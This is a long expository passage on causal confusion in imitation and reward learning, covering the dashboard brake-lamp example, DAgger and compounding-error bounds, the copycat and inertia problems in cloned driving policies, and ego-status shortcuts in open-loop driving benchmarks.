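# Causal confusion and spurious features in learning policies and rewards from human behaviour

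## Learning policies and rewards from human behaviour

Engineers often train a machine on human behaviour because nobody can write down exactly what the machine should do. Driving is the usual example, since a person can drive well for hours without being able to state how much speed to give up for a given amount of caution. The training data are either demonstrations, which are recordings of a person doing the task, or comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two attempts. A learning algorithm uses these data to produce either a policy, which maps what the machine observes to what it does next, or a reward function, which gives behaviour a numerical score that later training is meant to increase.

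Both kinds of data can contain spurious features, which correlate with good behaviour in the recordings without causing it. An algorithm that only has to fit the data has no reason to avoid these features. Relying on them doesn't hurt performance on held-out data (recordings that the engineers kept back for testing), because the correlation holds there too, but the system can fail when it acts and the correlation breaks. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car whose camera image includes the dashboard, where a lamp lights up whenever the driver brakes. The lamp predicts braking very well, since a driver who is braking now was usually braking a moment ago. A neural network can therefore fit the recordings by braking only when the lamp is on. On the road, nobody presses the pedal first, so the lamp stays dark and the network never brakes.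 Causal confusion, which this paper and some others also call causal misidentification, is this reliance on spurious features instead of the true causes, with failure once the correlation breaks.

### Three ways of learning from people

Behavioural cloning, the simplest method, takes a set of pairs, each an observation o and the action a that the demonstrator took on seeing it, and produces a policy π. Training is ordinary supervised learning. The algorithm adjusts π to maximise the sum of log π(a | o) over all recorded pairs, which makes the demonstrator's actions as probable as possible. Cloning needs no reward function, and the machine does not have to attempt the real task until training is over. This convenience has made it very common in robotics. Cloned robot policies now usually predict a short run of future actions, a "chunk", from each observation. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues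 (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, know of almost no large robot-training effort since 2023 without chunking.

Inverse reinforcement learning also starts from demonstrations, but it outputs a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour is good. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defines the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Parr's lecture slides, *Learning From Observing Behavior* (2024), relax this assumption about the demonstrator to "(near) optimal" and add that the learner may or may not know how the world responds to actions. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004), the reward is a weighted sum of known features. For a driver, these might be speed, distance to the next car and time spent off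 the road, and the algorithm looks for weights that account for the driving. A planner, or reinforcement learning (training by trial and error against a reward), then turns the reward into a policy. Demonstrations alone do not determine the weights. If every weight is zero, all behaviour is equally good and the demonstrator's is trivially optimal, so each method needs another rule for choosing among the rewards that fit.

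Some behaviour is easy to recognise but hard to demonstrate, such as a backflip by a simulated robot with an inhuman body. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, learned rewards for such behaviour from human comparisons. A person watches two video clips of the policy acting, each one to two seconds long, and marks one as better, both as equal, or the pair as impossible to compare. A neural network, called the reward model, learns to predict these marks. Meanwhile, the policy trains against the reward model's current scores and produces new clips to compare. Contractors took three to five seconds per query on average, and about an hour of feedback was enough to train the backflip.

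To get from a score to a predicted choice, Christiano and colleagues used a formula that statisticians know as the Bradley-Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the total rewards that the model assigns to two clips, then

P(B preferred to A) = exp r(B) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B)).

If r(B) = 2 and r(A) = 1, then exp 2 is about 7.39, exp 1 is about 2.72, and the probability that the person picks B is 7.39 / 10.11, or about 0.73. Rewards of 12 and 11 give the same probability, because only the difference counts. Chess ratings work the same way, in that the gap between two players' Elo points is used to estimate how likely one is to beat the other. Training lowers the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the person's actual choice. With the rewards above, that loss is 0.31 if the person picked B and 1.31 if the person picked A, so a surprising choice changes the two scores much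 more. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that a rater answers at random one time in ten, because people still make mistakes when one clip is clearly better. That assumption lowers the probability from 0.73 to about 0.71.

### Why held-out accuracy does not certify a policy that acts

A test on held-out data is informative when the test cases come from the same source as the cases met in use. For a program that labels photographs, this is often close enough to true, and a wrong label on one photograph doesn't affect the next. A policy's output, however, changes its later input. In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) describe two ways this happens. An action changes the state of the world, which changes the next observation. Many policies also receive their own previous action directly as an input.

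Suppose a cloned driving policy steers slightly too far to the right, bringing the car nearer the kerb than the demonstrator ever let it get. The recordings contain few or no examples from that position, so the policy's next action is more likely to be wrong and may take the car even further off course. This process is called compounding error. The gap between the situations in the training data and those met in use is called distribution shift, or covariate shift when only the distribution of the inputs changes. Open-loop evaluation, which scores a policy's predictions on recorded data, cannot detect compounding error because the demonstrator is always steering in the recordings. Closed-loop evaluation lets the policy act and scores the result.

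Lazzati and colleagues use held-out error only for analysis, not as a proxy for task success, and their results support this caution. On 90 simulated manipulation tasks, with 50 human demonstrations each, a policy that computed one action from each new observation succeeded 68.9 percent of the time, compared with 89.2 percent for a policy that executed chunks of actions. Part of that gap is unrelated to compounding error. Human demonstrators pause, for instance while gripping a drawer handle, and the current image alone does not show how long a pause has lasted. But on several tasks the two policies predicted held-out actions about equally well and still differed widely in success. A policy that always used an observation from some steps earlier did better still, succeeding 94.0 percent of the time. Lazzati and colleagues suggest that this is because an earlier observation comes from a moment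 when less error had built up, so it looks more like the training data. They prove this for smooth, deterministic systems.

A learned reward has a similar problem, which appears when a policy is trained on it. The reward model may rank held-out pairs correctly, but Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* that training a policy to maximise the model's scores moves the policy away from the behaviour in the model's training data.

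### The classical bounds, and DAgger

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates a bound by Ross and Bagnell on the harm from compounding errors. Let T be the number of steps in the task, and let ε be the probability that the cloned policy picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations that the *expert* visits. If each step costs between 0 and 1, the cloned policy's expected total cost exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. This is because the chance of making any mistake within T steps is at most Tε, and after a mistake the policy may be somewhere unfamiliar and do badly for the rest of the task, which adds at most T to the cost. Multiplying the two gives T²ε. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the bound allows an extra cost of 10 out of a possible 100, whereas mistakes with no after-effects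 would add at most 0.1. On some tasks the extra cost does grow with the square of T, so no proof can remove the square in general.

The remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It runs as follows.

1. The expert demonstrates the task, and behavioural cloning produces a first policy.
2. That policy performs the task itself, mistakes included.
3. The expert goes through the situations that the policy got into and labels each with the action that he or she would have taken there.
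4. The new pairs join all the earlier ones, and cloning on the enlarged dataset produces the next policy.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the procedure returns whichever policy did best in validation.

In an optional variant, the expert takes some of the actions in the early rounds, so that a poor first policy does not fill the dataset with situations that never arise under later policies.

With enough rounds, the excess cost is at most uTε plus a constant that does not grow with T, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the excess cost grows in proportion to T. The advantage over cloning disappears when one mistake is fatal, because u can then be as large as T. The two bounds also define ε differently. In DAgger's bound, ε is the error of the best available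 policy on the situations that the *learners* visited, which can be larger than cloning's ε if those situations are hard to imitate.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game with a track that floats in space, using a simple linear controller that steered from a small image. Cloning did not improve as the human expert supplied more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. DAgger produced a policy that never fell off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the cloned player often got stuck against an obstacle. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the data had no examples of getting free from right beside one. DAgger's player met such positions in training and learned to get out of them. The third task was reading handwritten words letter by letter, with the previous guess as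 an input. DAgger got 85.5 percent of characters correct, against 83.6 percent for ordinary supervised training. The gain was small because only a small part of the input depended on earlier guesses, so mistakes had little effect on later ones.

DAgger requires an expert's time and attention. Labelling steering angles for a car that somebody else is driving is awkward, and for many tasks no expert is available. Still, *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes DAgger as a standard method for reducing compounding errors.

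Later theory suggests that the T² figure does not always apply. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed that cloning with the logarithmic loss given above can achieve linear growth in T. Their result requires a deterministic expert, a policy class that includes the expert's policy, and one set of parameters for all time steps. If the total reward is also capped at a fixed amount, the dependence on T vanishes. In their tests on a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer tasks did not hurt performance. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports that cloning depends strongly on T in partially observable tasks, and DAgger less so. It suggests that misspecification, meaning that no policy available to the learner can match the expert, may matter more than a shortage of data.

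For robots with continuous controls, however, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that a smooth, deterministic imitator's error can grow exponentially with the horizon T, even in systems where disturbances die out by themselves. Predicting actions in chunks can avoid this exponential growth, as can training on demonstrations varied enough to cover the neighbourhood of the expert's path. Whether errors compound badly in behavioural cloning therefore depends a good deal on the task, the policy class and the data.

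None of these bounds depends on *which* features a policy uses. The lamp-watching car and a car that responds to pedestrians could have the same ε on the expert's recordings, and therefore the same guarantee, even though only the second can drive. Telling them apart requires a way to write down what causes what.

### Seeing a value and setting it

A causal graph is a diagram with a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effects, with no loops. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) describes a doctor who gives an expensive treatment mostly to very ill patients and a cheap one mostly to patients who are barely ill. The two treatments work equally well. Severity of illness has an arrow to treatment and another to recovery, which makes it a confounder, a common cause that produces a correlation between two variables even when neither affects the other.

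Suppose a doctor has 200 patients, 100 very ill and 100 mildly ill. Whichever treatment they take, 30 percent of the very ill and 90 percent of the mildly ill recover. The doctor gives the expensive treatment to 90 of the very ill and 10 of the mildly ill, and the cheap one to everybody else. Then 27 + 9 = 36 of the 100 patients on the expensive treatment recover, and 3 + 81 = 84 of the 100 on the cheap one do. So P(recovery | expensive) is 0.36 and P(recovery | cheap) is 0.84. Both figures are correct, and a program that has to predict recovery from the treatment alone should use them.

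Suppose the hospital concludes from the table that the cheap treatment is better and gives it to everyone. Then 30 + 90 = 120 of the 200 patients recover, which is 60 percent, far below 84. Giving everyone the expensive treatment would also have led to 60 percent recovering. Setting a variable X from outside like this is an intervention, written do(X), and it deletes every arrow that points into X in the graph. Treatment no longer depends on severity, so it no longer carries any information about severity. P(recovery | cheap) is the recovery rate among the patients to whom the doctor chose to give the cheap treatment, while P(recovery | do(cheap)) is the rate when all patients are given it. The two are equal when nothing confounds treatment and recovery.

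If the records include severity, an analyst can calculate the 60 percent figure without an experiment by averaging the recovery rates of the severity groups, weighted by group size. If the records leave it out, severity is a hidden confounder, and data on more patients of the same kind would only make the misleading figures of 36 and 84 percent more precise.

The brake lamp has the same structure. The driver's situation a moment ago, including whether the pedal was pressed, influences both the lamp and the braking now. P(brake | lamp on) is high, but wiring the lamp to a separate switch and turning it on would not make the driver brake, so P(brake | do(lamp on)) is the driver's usual rate of braking. De Haan and colleagues treat the change from the expert's driving to the policy's own as this kind of intervention on the policy's inputs X. Behavioural cloning fits P(A | X), the probability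 of the expert's action A given the recorded inputs, but a policy whose actions affect its own inputs requires P(A | do(X)).

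## How a cloned policy mistakes a correlate for a cause

In the dashboard example, de Haan and colleagues compare two hypothetical driving policies with identical architecture. Policy A, the lamp-watching policy, receives the full camera image, which shows both the windscreen and the dashboard. Policy B receives the same image with the dashboard blacked out. Both reach a low training loss, but only policy B drives well on the road, because policy A treats the lamp, an effect of braking, as its cause. Policy A drives worse even though it has more information, and de Haan and colleagues regard this as the telltale symptom of causal confusion.

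The symptom is odd because an extra input should do no harm when a system meets the same kind of data in use as in training. A learner can ignore the input, so the best achievable error either stays the same or falls. The lamp improves predictions on held-out data, so overfitting does not explain the symptom. Extra inputs can cause overfitting when the dataset is small, but the network then memorises accidents of its training examples and its predictions on held-out data get worse.

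### Why the lamp goes with braking

De Haan and colleagues explain the correlation with a causal graph that applies to almost any recorded task. Let Xₜ be what the learner observes at step t, split into separate variables such as "pedestrian ahead" and "lamp on", and let Aₜ be the expert's action. The variables in Xₜ that cause the action have an arrow to Aₜ. The others have no such arrow, and De Haan and colleagues call them nuisance variables. Another node, Zₜ, represents the previous observation and the previous action. It has an arrow to every variable in Xₜ, because what the camera sees now depends on what was there a moment ago and on what the driver did.

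In the car, Zₜ includes whether a pedestrian was in the road a moment earlier and whether the driver's foot was on the brake pedal. The pedestrian probably hasn't moved far, so Zₜ influences "pedestrian ahead", which influences braking. The pedal switched on the lamp, so Zₜ also influences "lamp on". The lamp and the braking are therefore correlated, although neither causes the other at step t. The same applies to any nuisance variable that carries information about the recent past, so such correlations are hard to avoid in recordings of someone acting over time.

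When the cloned policy takes over, its own actions replace the expert's in Zₜ. The arrow from the pedestrian to the expert's braking is unaffected, but the lamp now reflects what the policy did. De Haan and colleagues count a mistake about causes as causal confusion only if the policy also performs badly, so a policy that gives the lamp some weight but drives well does not qualify. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes causal confusion in measurable terms, as low loss in open-loop evaluation and poor performance in closed loop.

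The word "confounder" means different things in different papers. In the first version of the 2019 paper, de Haan and colleagues use it for the dashboard light. In the later version, they call the light a nuisance variable and keep "confounder" for Zₜ, which fits the word's usual meaning of a common cause. Several later papers still use "confounder" for the dashboard light and similar features.

### A worked example

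A small calculation shows when copying the lamp fits the data best. Suppose a pedestrian is in front of the car on half of all steps, and whether one is there changes from one step to the next with probability 0.05. The expert brakes exactly when a pedestrian is there, and the lamp shows the previous action. The learner also has a pedestrian detector, which errs independently on each step with probability 0.1.

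In the recordings, the lamp matches the expert's current action unless the situation has just switched, so it is right 95 percent of the time. The detector is right 90 percent of the time. The odds of being right are therefore 19 to 1 for the lamp and 9 to 1 for the detector. On the 14 percent of steps where they disagree, the odds are 19 to 9 that the lamp is right. The table gives the four cases.

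| Lamp | Detector | Share of recorded steps | Probability that the expert brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | pedestrian | 43% | 0.99 |
| on | nobody | 7% | 0.68 |
| off | pedestrian | 7% | 0.32 |
| off | nobody | 43% | 0.01 |

In every row, the more likely action is the one the lamp shows. The best predictor from these two inputs therefore copies the lamp, ignores the detector and scores 95 percent on held-out data. More recordings would make the estimates of these probabilities more precise but would not change the probabilities themselves.

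When the policy drives the car and starts without braking, the lamp is off, so the policy does not brake at the next step either, and the lamp stays off. It therefore never brakes, and agrees with the expert only on the steps with nobody in front of the car, which are about half of the total. A policy that used only the detector would have scored lower in testing, at 90 percent, but it would stay at 90 percent in use, because the detector's errors do not depend on what the car did before.

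The failure is milder if the policy samples its actions from the probabilities in the table instead of always taking the likelier one. It then sometimes brakes in response to the detector while the lamp is off, and the lamp then helps keep it braking. It agrees with the expert on about 93 percent of recorded steps and about 82 percent of steps in use. The second figure is much better than half, but still worse than with no lamp.

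If the detector erred on only 4 percent of steps, its odds of being right would be 24 to 1, and the best predictor would follow it rather than copy the expert's previous action. In this example, copying predicts better when the expert's action persists more reliably than the learner can detect the reason for it.

### What the do(X) claim amounts to

In the worked example, P(brake | lamp on) is 0.95 and P(brake | do(lamp on)) is 0.5. If the detector registers a pedestrian, the expert brakes with probability 0.9 whether an engineer turns the lamp on or off. A policy fitted to these interventional probabilities would rely on the detector.

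De Haan and colleagues generalise this by treating a shift in the inputs as an intervention on X. Knowing P(A | do(X)) for every X is then sufficient for robustness, because a policy that matches it responds as the expert would however the inputs have shifted. They then prove, under three assumptions, that any learner that has this distribution right must also have the causal graph right. The proof compares the expert's true graph with the learner's.

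- Both graphs have the form described above, so they can differ only in which of the observed variables have an arrow to the action. This presupposes that somebody has already split the observation into meaningful variables.
- The learner's P(A | do(X)) equals the expert's for every observation and every action, including combinations that never occur in the recordings.
- The learner's model is faithful, which means that its graph accounts for every independence in its probabilities. This rules out coincidences in which a real cause appears to have no effect because two influences cancel exactly.

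Intervening on X deletes the arrows from Zₜ, so a variable in X can now be related to the action only through its own arrow. If "lamp on" had an arrow to braking in the learner's graph but not in the expert's, braking would depend on the lamp only in the learner's model. The two models' interventional probabilities would then differ, which contradicts the second assumption. So the two graphs have the same arrows.

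Matching P(A | do(X)) everywhere is necessary only for a policy that has to withstand *every* change in its inputs. If an instructor kept working the pedal, the lamp would still predict braking, and policy A would look fine. The proof does not establish that cloning picks the wrong graph, or how much harm a slightly wrong graph does.

Faithfulness also fails in one of the paper's own test tasks. In MountainCar, a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to climb a hill, and the previous state and action fully determine each state. De Haan and colleagues estimated how much information each input carries about the expert's action. The two true causes carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits, and a nuisance variable carried 0.654. Given Zₜ, these figures fell to 0.013, 0.019 and 0.027. A program that looks for causes by testing for independence in the recordings would therefore classify none of the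 three inputs as a cause. The main step of the proof is less affected, because do(X) cuts the link with the past that made the state so predictable. But standard tests on recorded data cannot recover the graph in such a task, so the paper's remedy, a search over possible graphs, relies on interventions.

The worked example also differs from the paper's graph in that the pedestrian is hidden from the learner, which has only a noisy reading. In the graph, the learner observes the causes themselves. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) deals with such noisy readings, and it places the 2019 paper among studies of spurious correlations that arise without any hidden variable. That has led to the objection that nothing in the 2019 setting is confounded.

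Another definition, from *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025), uses do() to describe a robust policy directly. It divides the factors behind an observation into those that matter for the decision, S, and all the others, T. A policy is robust if its actions have the same distribution under do(S = s, T = t) and do(S = s, T = t′), for any s, t and t′. The lamp-copying policy fails this test because switching the lamp by hand changes what the policy does. As Banayeeanzade and colleagues point out, a policy that always takes the same action passes the test but is useless, so robustness in this sense is not enough for good driving.

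### The 2019 tests

To see whether real networks behave like policy A, de Haan and colleagues cloned experts on five tasks: MountainCar, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. They trained these expert policies by reinforcement learning instead of using human experts. They then trained the clones under two conditions, with the same network architecture and demonstrations but different inputs. In the "confounded" condition, the input included the expert's previous action. For MountainCar and Hopper, this was an additional number at a position the learner did not know. For the games, it was a small digit printed on the screen. In the "original" condition, random noise replaced the additional number, and the game images had no digit.

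They also varied the size of the datasets, which in the first version of the paper ranged from 100 to 5,000 samples for MountainCar, from 100 to 300,000 for Hopper and from 10,000 to 800,000 for Pong. As the data grew, policies trained without the previous action as an input earned rewards approaching the expert's, while those trained with it either needed many more demonstrations to do equally well or never did.

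Validation loss did not reveal this problem. In Pong, the policies that saw the previous action had a lower loss on held-out demonstrations than the policies that did not, but they earned less reward when they played. This is the best evidence in the tests against plain overfitting, since overfitting to the digit would have raised the held-out loss. Some overfitting probably still occurred. The paper describes validation error as near zero, but in its first version de Haan and colleagues plotted Pong's validation loss on a scale whose lowest label is 0.50, while the scale for training loss starts at zero.

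More demonstrations helped on some tasks, which would not happen if copying the previous action were always the best predictor. In the worked example, it was the best predictor only because the detector was poor. MountainCar's state contains the true causes without noise, so copying is only a good approximation, and it fails when the expert changes its action. A small dataset contains few of these changes, so a network can nearly fit the data without learning what triggers them. A larger dataset contains more of them. This explanation fits the results, but the tests did not isolate it.

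A comparison with generative adversarial imitation learning also supports the idea that the trouble lies in learning from recordings alone. In this method, the policy acts during training and learns to produce behaviour that resembles the expert's. On Hopper, its rewards did not differ significantly with and without the previous action as an input. Because the policy experiences the consequences of its own actions, training reveals how well copying the previous action works. However, the method needed about 1,500 episodes of practice on Hopper, whereas cloning needs none, and it never did better than chance on the Atari games.

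### Planted correlates, and one that was already there

De Haan and colleagues added the correlate themselves in all five tasks. They describe the additions as deliberate nuisance variables that stand in for scenes containing traces of past actions, and they call their settings somewhat simpler than the real ones. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020), co-authored by Jayaraman, also calls them simplified environments. A clean, exact record of the previous action is about as strong a correlate as a learner could get. The tests therefore show that cloning *can* fail in this way, but they are a poor guide to how much reward an ordinary cloned policy loses. For evidence from less artificial settings, de Haan and colleagues (2019) point to driving systems that did worse when given a history of the car's positions.

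Two later groups repeated the planted-digit test on more games, with mixed results. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) covers 27 Atari games, with demonstrations from a program trained by reinforcement learning. Scores are on a scale where 0 percent is random play and 100 percent is a human's score. The mean score for ordinary cloning was 82.0 percent without the digit and 73.2 percent with it, while the median fell only from 46.7 to 44.1 percent. Scores were lower with the digit in 18 games, unchanged in one and higher in eight, including Enduro and UpNDown, two of the three games from 2019. One possible reason for the higher scores is that these policies received a single frame, whereas those of de Haan and colleagues received two. A single frame does not show which way anything is moving, so the previous action may have given the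 policy useful information.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues used human players instead, recording 1,160 minutes of play on 15 games. They trained eight networks per game and condition and tested each with 100 random seeds. Cloning scored lower with the digit in all 15 games, including Enduro and UpNDown. The loss ranged from about 1 percent in Freeway to 64 percent in DemonAttack, with a median of about a quarter. The harm from the same planted feature therefore depends heavily on the game, and apparently also on the demonstrator and what else the policy can see.

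The 27-game study also tested whether held-out data could help choose among the networks that a training run produces. On Pong with the digit, accuracy on five held-out demonstrations did not track the game score, so stopping training when validation accuracy peaked did not solve the problem.

The same study found a correlate in Pong that was already part of the original game. The screen shows the score, which has no bearing on where the paddle should go. Cloned policies trained on the normal screen played poorly, whether or not the score was hidden during play. Policies trained with the score hidden played well in both cases, so again the policies with less information did better.

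## Copying past actions in driving and robot control

De Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the policy's input, but a policy can often infer that action from ordinary observations. Engineers often supply the last few camera frames because a single frame does not show how fast the car ahead is moving. Consecutive frames also show how the policy's own car or robot has just moved, and therefore roughly which action it took. The policy can then recover the demonstrator's previous action from its inputs and repeat it, a form of causal confusion that *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, by Wen, Lin and colleagues, calls the copycat problem.

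Their example is a car waiting at a red light. Suppose there are only two actions, braking (0) and pressing the throttle (1). The expert's recorded actions run 0, 0, ..., 0, 1, 1, ..., 1, with a single change when the light turns green. A policy that repeats the expert's last action is wrong only at that change. In a one-minute recording at ten frames a second, that is one error in 600 frames, and the policy scores about the same on held-out recordings of other traffic lights. On the road, however, the previous action is the policy's own, so once the car is braking it keeps braking and never moves off.

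Wen and colleagues propose that the problem arises when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and past actions are easy to recover from the observation history. The policy can then predict the next action accurately by copying the previous one. Both conditions are common in control tasks, and a higher frame rate strengthens the correlation. At twenty frames a second, the same minute at the traffic light has 1,200 frames and still only one change.

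### Testing whether clones repeat themselves

If a cloned policy copies its past actions, its next action should be easier to predict from its earlier ones than the expert's is. Wen and colleagues tested this on six robots simulated in the MuJoCo physics simulator. They removed velocities and external forces from the observations, leaving only joint positions, and gave the policy the current and previous observations. They then trained a small separate network to predict each action from the previous nine, once on the expert's behaviour and once on the cloned policy's.

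The clone's actions were easier to predict than the expert's on all six tasks. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the mean squared prediction error was 0.00860 for the expert and 0.00107 for the clone. One clone of Walker2D, a two-legged robot, kept its right knee extended when it should have bent it, and fell over. Some clones of HalfCheetah, a running robot, never started moving.

Clones that were more predictable relative to their expert also tended to earn less. On HalfCheetah, the expert's prediction error was 3.3 times the clone's, and the clone earned 61 percent of the expert's reward. The error ratio was 5.4 on Walker2D, 8.0 on Hopper and 38.5 on Humanoid, where the clones earned 24, 16 and 11 percent of the expert's reward. This is suggestive, but the tasks differ in many other ways, and a policy that has failed for an unrelated reason can also be predictable, such as one that leaves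 the robot standing still. Better evidence would come from reducing the copying and seeing whether the reward rises, which Wen and colleagues also tried.

The same tests show that leaving out the history is a poor solution. Policies given two observations got higher rewards than policies given one on five of the six tasks, despite the copying. On HalfCheetah, the average reward was 820 with two observations and −38 with one, because a single set of joint positions does not show which way anything is moving.

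### Cars that do not stop, and cars that do not restart

Researchers had reported that a history of observations can make a cloned driving policy worse before the term "copycat problem" existed. Wen and colleagues cite a 2005 report, *Off-Road Obstacle Avoidance through End-to-End Learning*, in which Muller, LeCun and colleagues trained a network to steer a mobile robot around obstacles.

Thirteen years later, *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) described the problem at Waymo, a self-driving car company. The network received a top-down drawing of the road, with the car's past positions shown as a trail of dots, and predicted where the car should go next. It trained on 30 million examples from about 60 days of driving. The dots are evenly spaced in time, so they get closer together when the car slows down, and a network can learn to stop at a stop sign only when the trail already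 shows the car slowing. When that network drives, the trail shows slowing only if the network has already slowed the car, so it never begins to slow and never stops.

Bansal and colleagues responded with past-motion dropout. In half of the training examples they removed the car's past positions and left only its current one, so the network had to predict the stop from something else, such as the sign. Extrapolating past motion still works on the other half, though, and nothing in this procedure prevents a flexible network from learning a separate rule for each case. The finished system drove a real car and handled stop signs, but its training also included artificially perturbed trajectories and extra penalties for collisions and for leaving the road, so this success doesn't show how well dropout works alone.

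Dropout also hurts performance when the policy needs the history. Wen and colleagues applied it to the earlier observation in six robot tasks, and it scored lower than ordinary cloning with both observations on five of them. ChauffeurNet stored the car's past positions in a separate image, so the engineers could erase them without losing other information. In the robot tasks, erasing the earlier observation hides the previous action but also removes the policy's only source of information about velocity.

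The car's current speed can cause this trouble even when the policy sees only one frame. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, cloned a program that drove in CARLA, a driving simulator. The policy received one image, a navigation command and the car's speed, which it needed to know when to accelerate or brake. But in the recordings, a stationary car almost always stayed still at the next step, so low speed predicted no throttle. The cloned cars stopped too often and had difficulty setting off again, which Codevilla and colleagues call the inertia problem.

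Codevilla and colleagues counted an inertia failure when the car stood still, without using the throttle, for at least eight seconds before the time limit. The share of these failures rose with the amount of training data. They blame a lack of variety, since extra hours of driving mostly add more of the most common behaviour. On empty roads, in a town and weather that were both new to the policy, raising the demonstrations from 10 hours to 100 cut the share of completed trips from about 91 percent to 55 percent. Timeouts, which include the inertia failures, rose from 4 to 42 percent. But in the new town under familiar weather, timeouts fell from about 13 to 8 percent. Results also varied a good deal with the random seed. Of two policies that differed only in their seed, one was more prone to collisions and the other to needless stops.

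To reduce the inertia problem, Codevilla and colleagues added a second output to the network that predicted the car's speed from the image. This trains the image features to include cues related to speed, such as free space ahead or the state of a traffic light, so the policy depends less on the speed input. The policy keeps that input, so the change has little downside. In the new town and weather, it raised the share of trips completed from 66 to 90 percent on empty roads and from 13 to 24 percent in dense traffic, but only from 54 to 56 percent in regular traffic. Some cars still failed to restart.

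*Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) took this idea further with a two-stage policy. The first stage learns to predict whether the car should move and passes a summary to the second, which produces the driving commands. This also reduced inertia failures, but some still occurred at traffic lights. Busier roads can help, because another car pulling away may get a stalled policy moving.

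*Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Devin and colleagues, 2019) gives the clearest comparison of driving with and without history. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the navigation system of the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, using 2.5 million frames. The policy received the camera image and a top-down view of nearby cars and pedestrians. In one version, the top-down view also showed the policy's own car's past positions. The policy was tested in eight places that were not in the training data. If it got stuck or stopped for 30 seconds, the game's own driver took over temporarily, which counted as an intervention.

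With the history, the held-out error fell from 0.989 to 0.834, but the average distance between interventions fell from 268.95 to 144.92 and collisions per 100 metres rose from 3.38 to 6.49. (Wang and colleagues call the error figure perplexity but describe it as a negative log-likelihood.) When they drew the top-down view with north always at the top, instead of the car's direction of travel, the history again improved the held-out error and reduced the distance between interventions, from 235.85 to 96.70. The collision figures varied widely between runs, but the effect had the same direction in both versions.

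Wang and colleagues also added a road map, which reduced the distance to 218.94 in the first version. The map slightly increased the held-out error, to 1.010, so ordinary overfitting could explain that result. It explains the result for history less easily. The training data also included recoveries from small random disturbances, so a complete lack of recoveries cannot be the cause. De Haan and colleagues call these figures strong evidence of causal confusion. Wang and colleagues blamed cloning's tendency to overfit to the expert's data distribution, an explanation closer to covariate shift.

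### The car's own speed on nuScenes

Much of the later research on driving uses open-loop evaluation, which tests a planner on recordings instead of in a simulator. A common choice is nuScenes, a public dataset of real drives. The planner receives camera images and predicts the car's positions over the next three seconds. Its error is the average distance between the predicted positions and the ones the human driver reached.

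Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, found that planners could use the car's own motion, or "ego status", as a shortcut. Ego status includes velocity, acceleration and yaw angle (the direction the car is pointing). About 73.9 percent of the nuScenes dataset consists of driving straight ahead, where a planner can usually do well by continuing the current motion. Li and colleagues trained a small network, Ego-MLP, that received only ego status and a navigation command, and compared it with full systems such as VAD, which detects other vehicles and maps the road before it plans. They also measured how often the planned path hit the edge of the road.

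| Planner | Average error (metres) | Paths that hit the road edge |
|---|---|---|
| VAD without the car's own motion | 1.25 | 3.82% |
| VAD with the car's own motion | 0.37 | 2.47% |
| The same VAD, given blank images | 0.46 | 3.71% |
| Ego-MLP, no images | 0.35 | 2.93% |
| Straight ahead at the current speed | 0.83 | 8.62% |

Ego-MLP matched VAD on distance error without any view of the road. Blank images stopped VAD from detecting anything but added only nine centimetres to its average error. Setting VAD's speed input to zero raised the error to 6.16 metres.

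The speed test is weaker evidence against the planner than the last figure suggests. A car's speed, unlike its brake lamp, affects where it will be in three seconds, so any planner that uses speed properly will go wrong if the speed is false. Speed becomes a spurious feature when the planner relies on it instead of the reasons to change speed, such as a red light or a stationary vehicle ahead. The result with blank images is better evidence of that, because it shows how little the planner's score depended on those reasons.

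A planner's average error can even get worse when it uses information about the road. Li and colleagues built a simple planner that did not use the car's own motion, then trained it to map the road as well. Its average error rose from 0.55 to 0.96 metres, but its collision rate in turns fell from 2.25 to 0.78 percent. Turns make up only about 13 percent of the evaluation scenes, so the average mostly reflects straight driving, where the mapping task increased the error.

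### Removing the previous action from the history

Since the policy often needs its history, several groups have tried to remove only the information that makes copying possible. Wen and colleagues did this with an adversary, a second network trained against the policy. They split the policy into an encoder, which turns the observation history into a list of numbers, eₜ, and a decoder, which turns eₜ into the next action, Aₜ. The adversary learns to predict the previous action, Aₜ₋₁, from eₜ, while the encoder learns to make that prediction as hard as possible.

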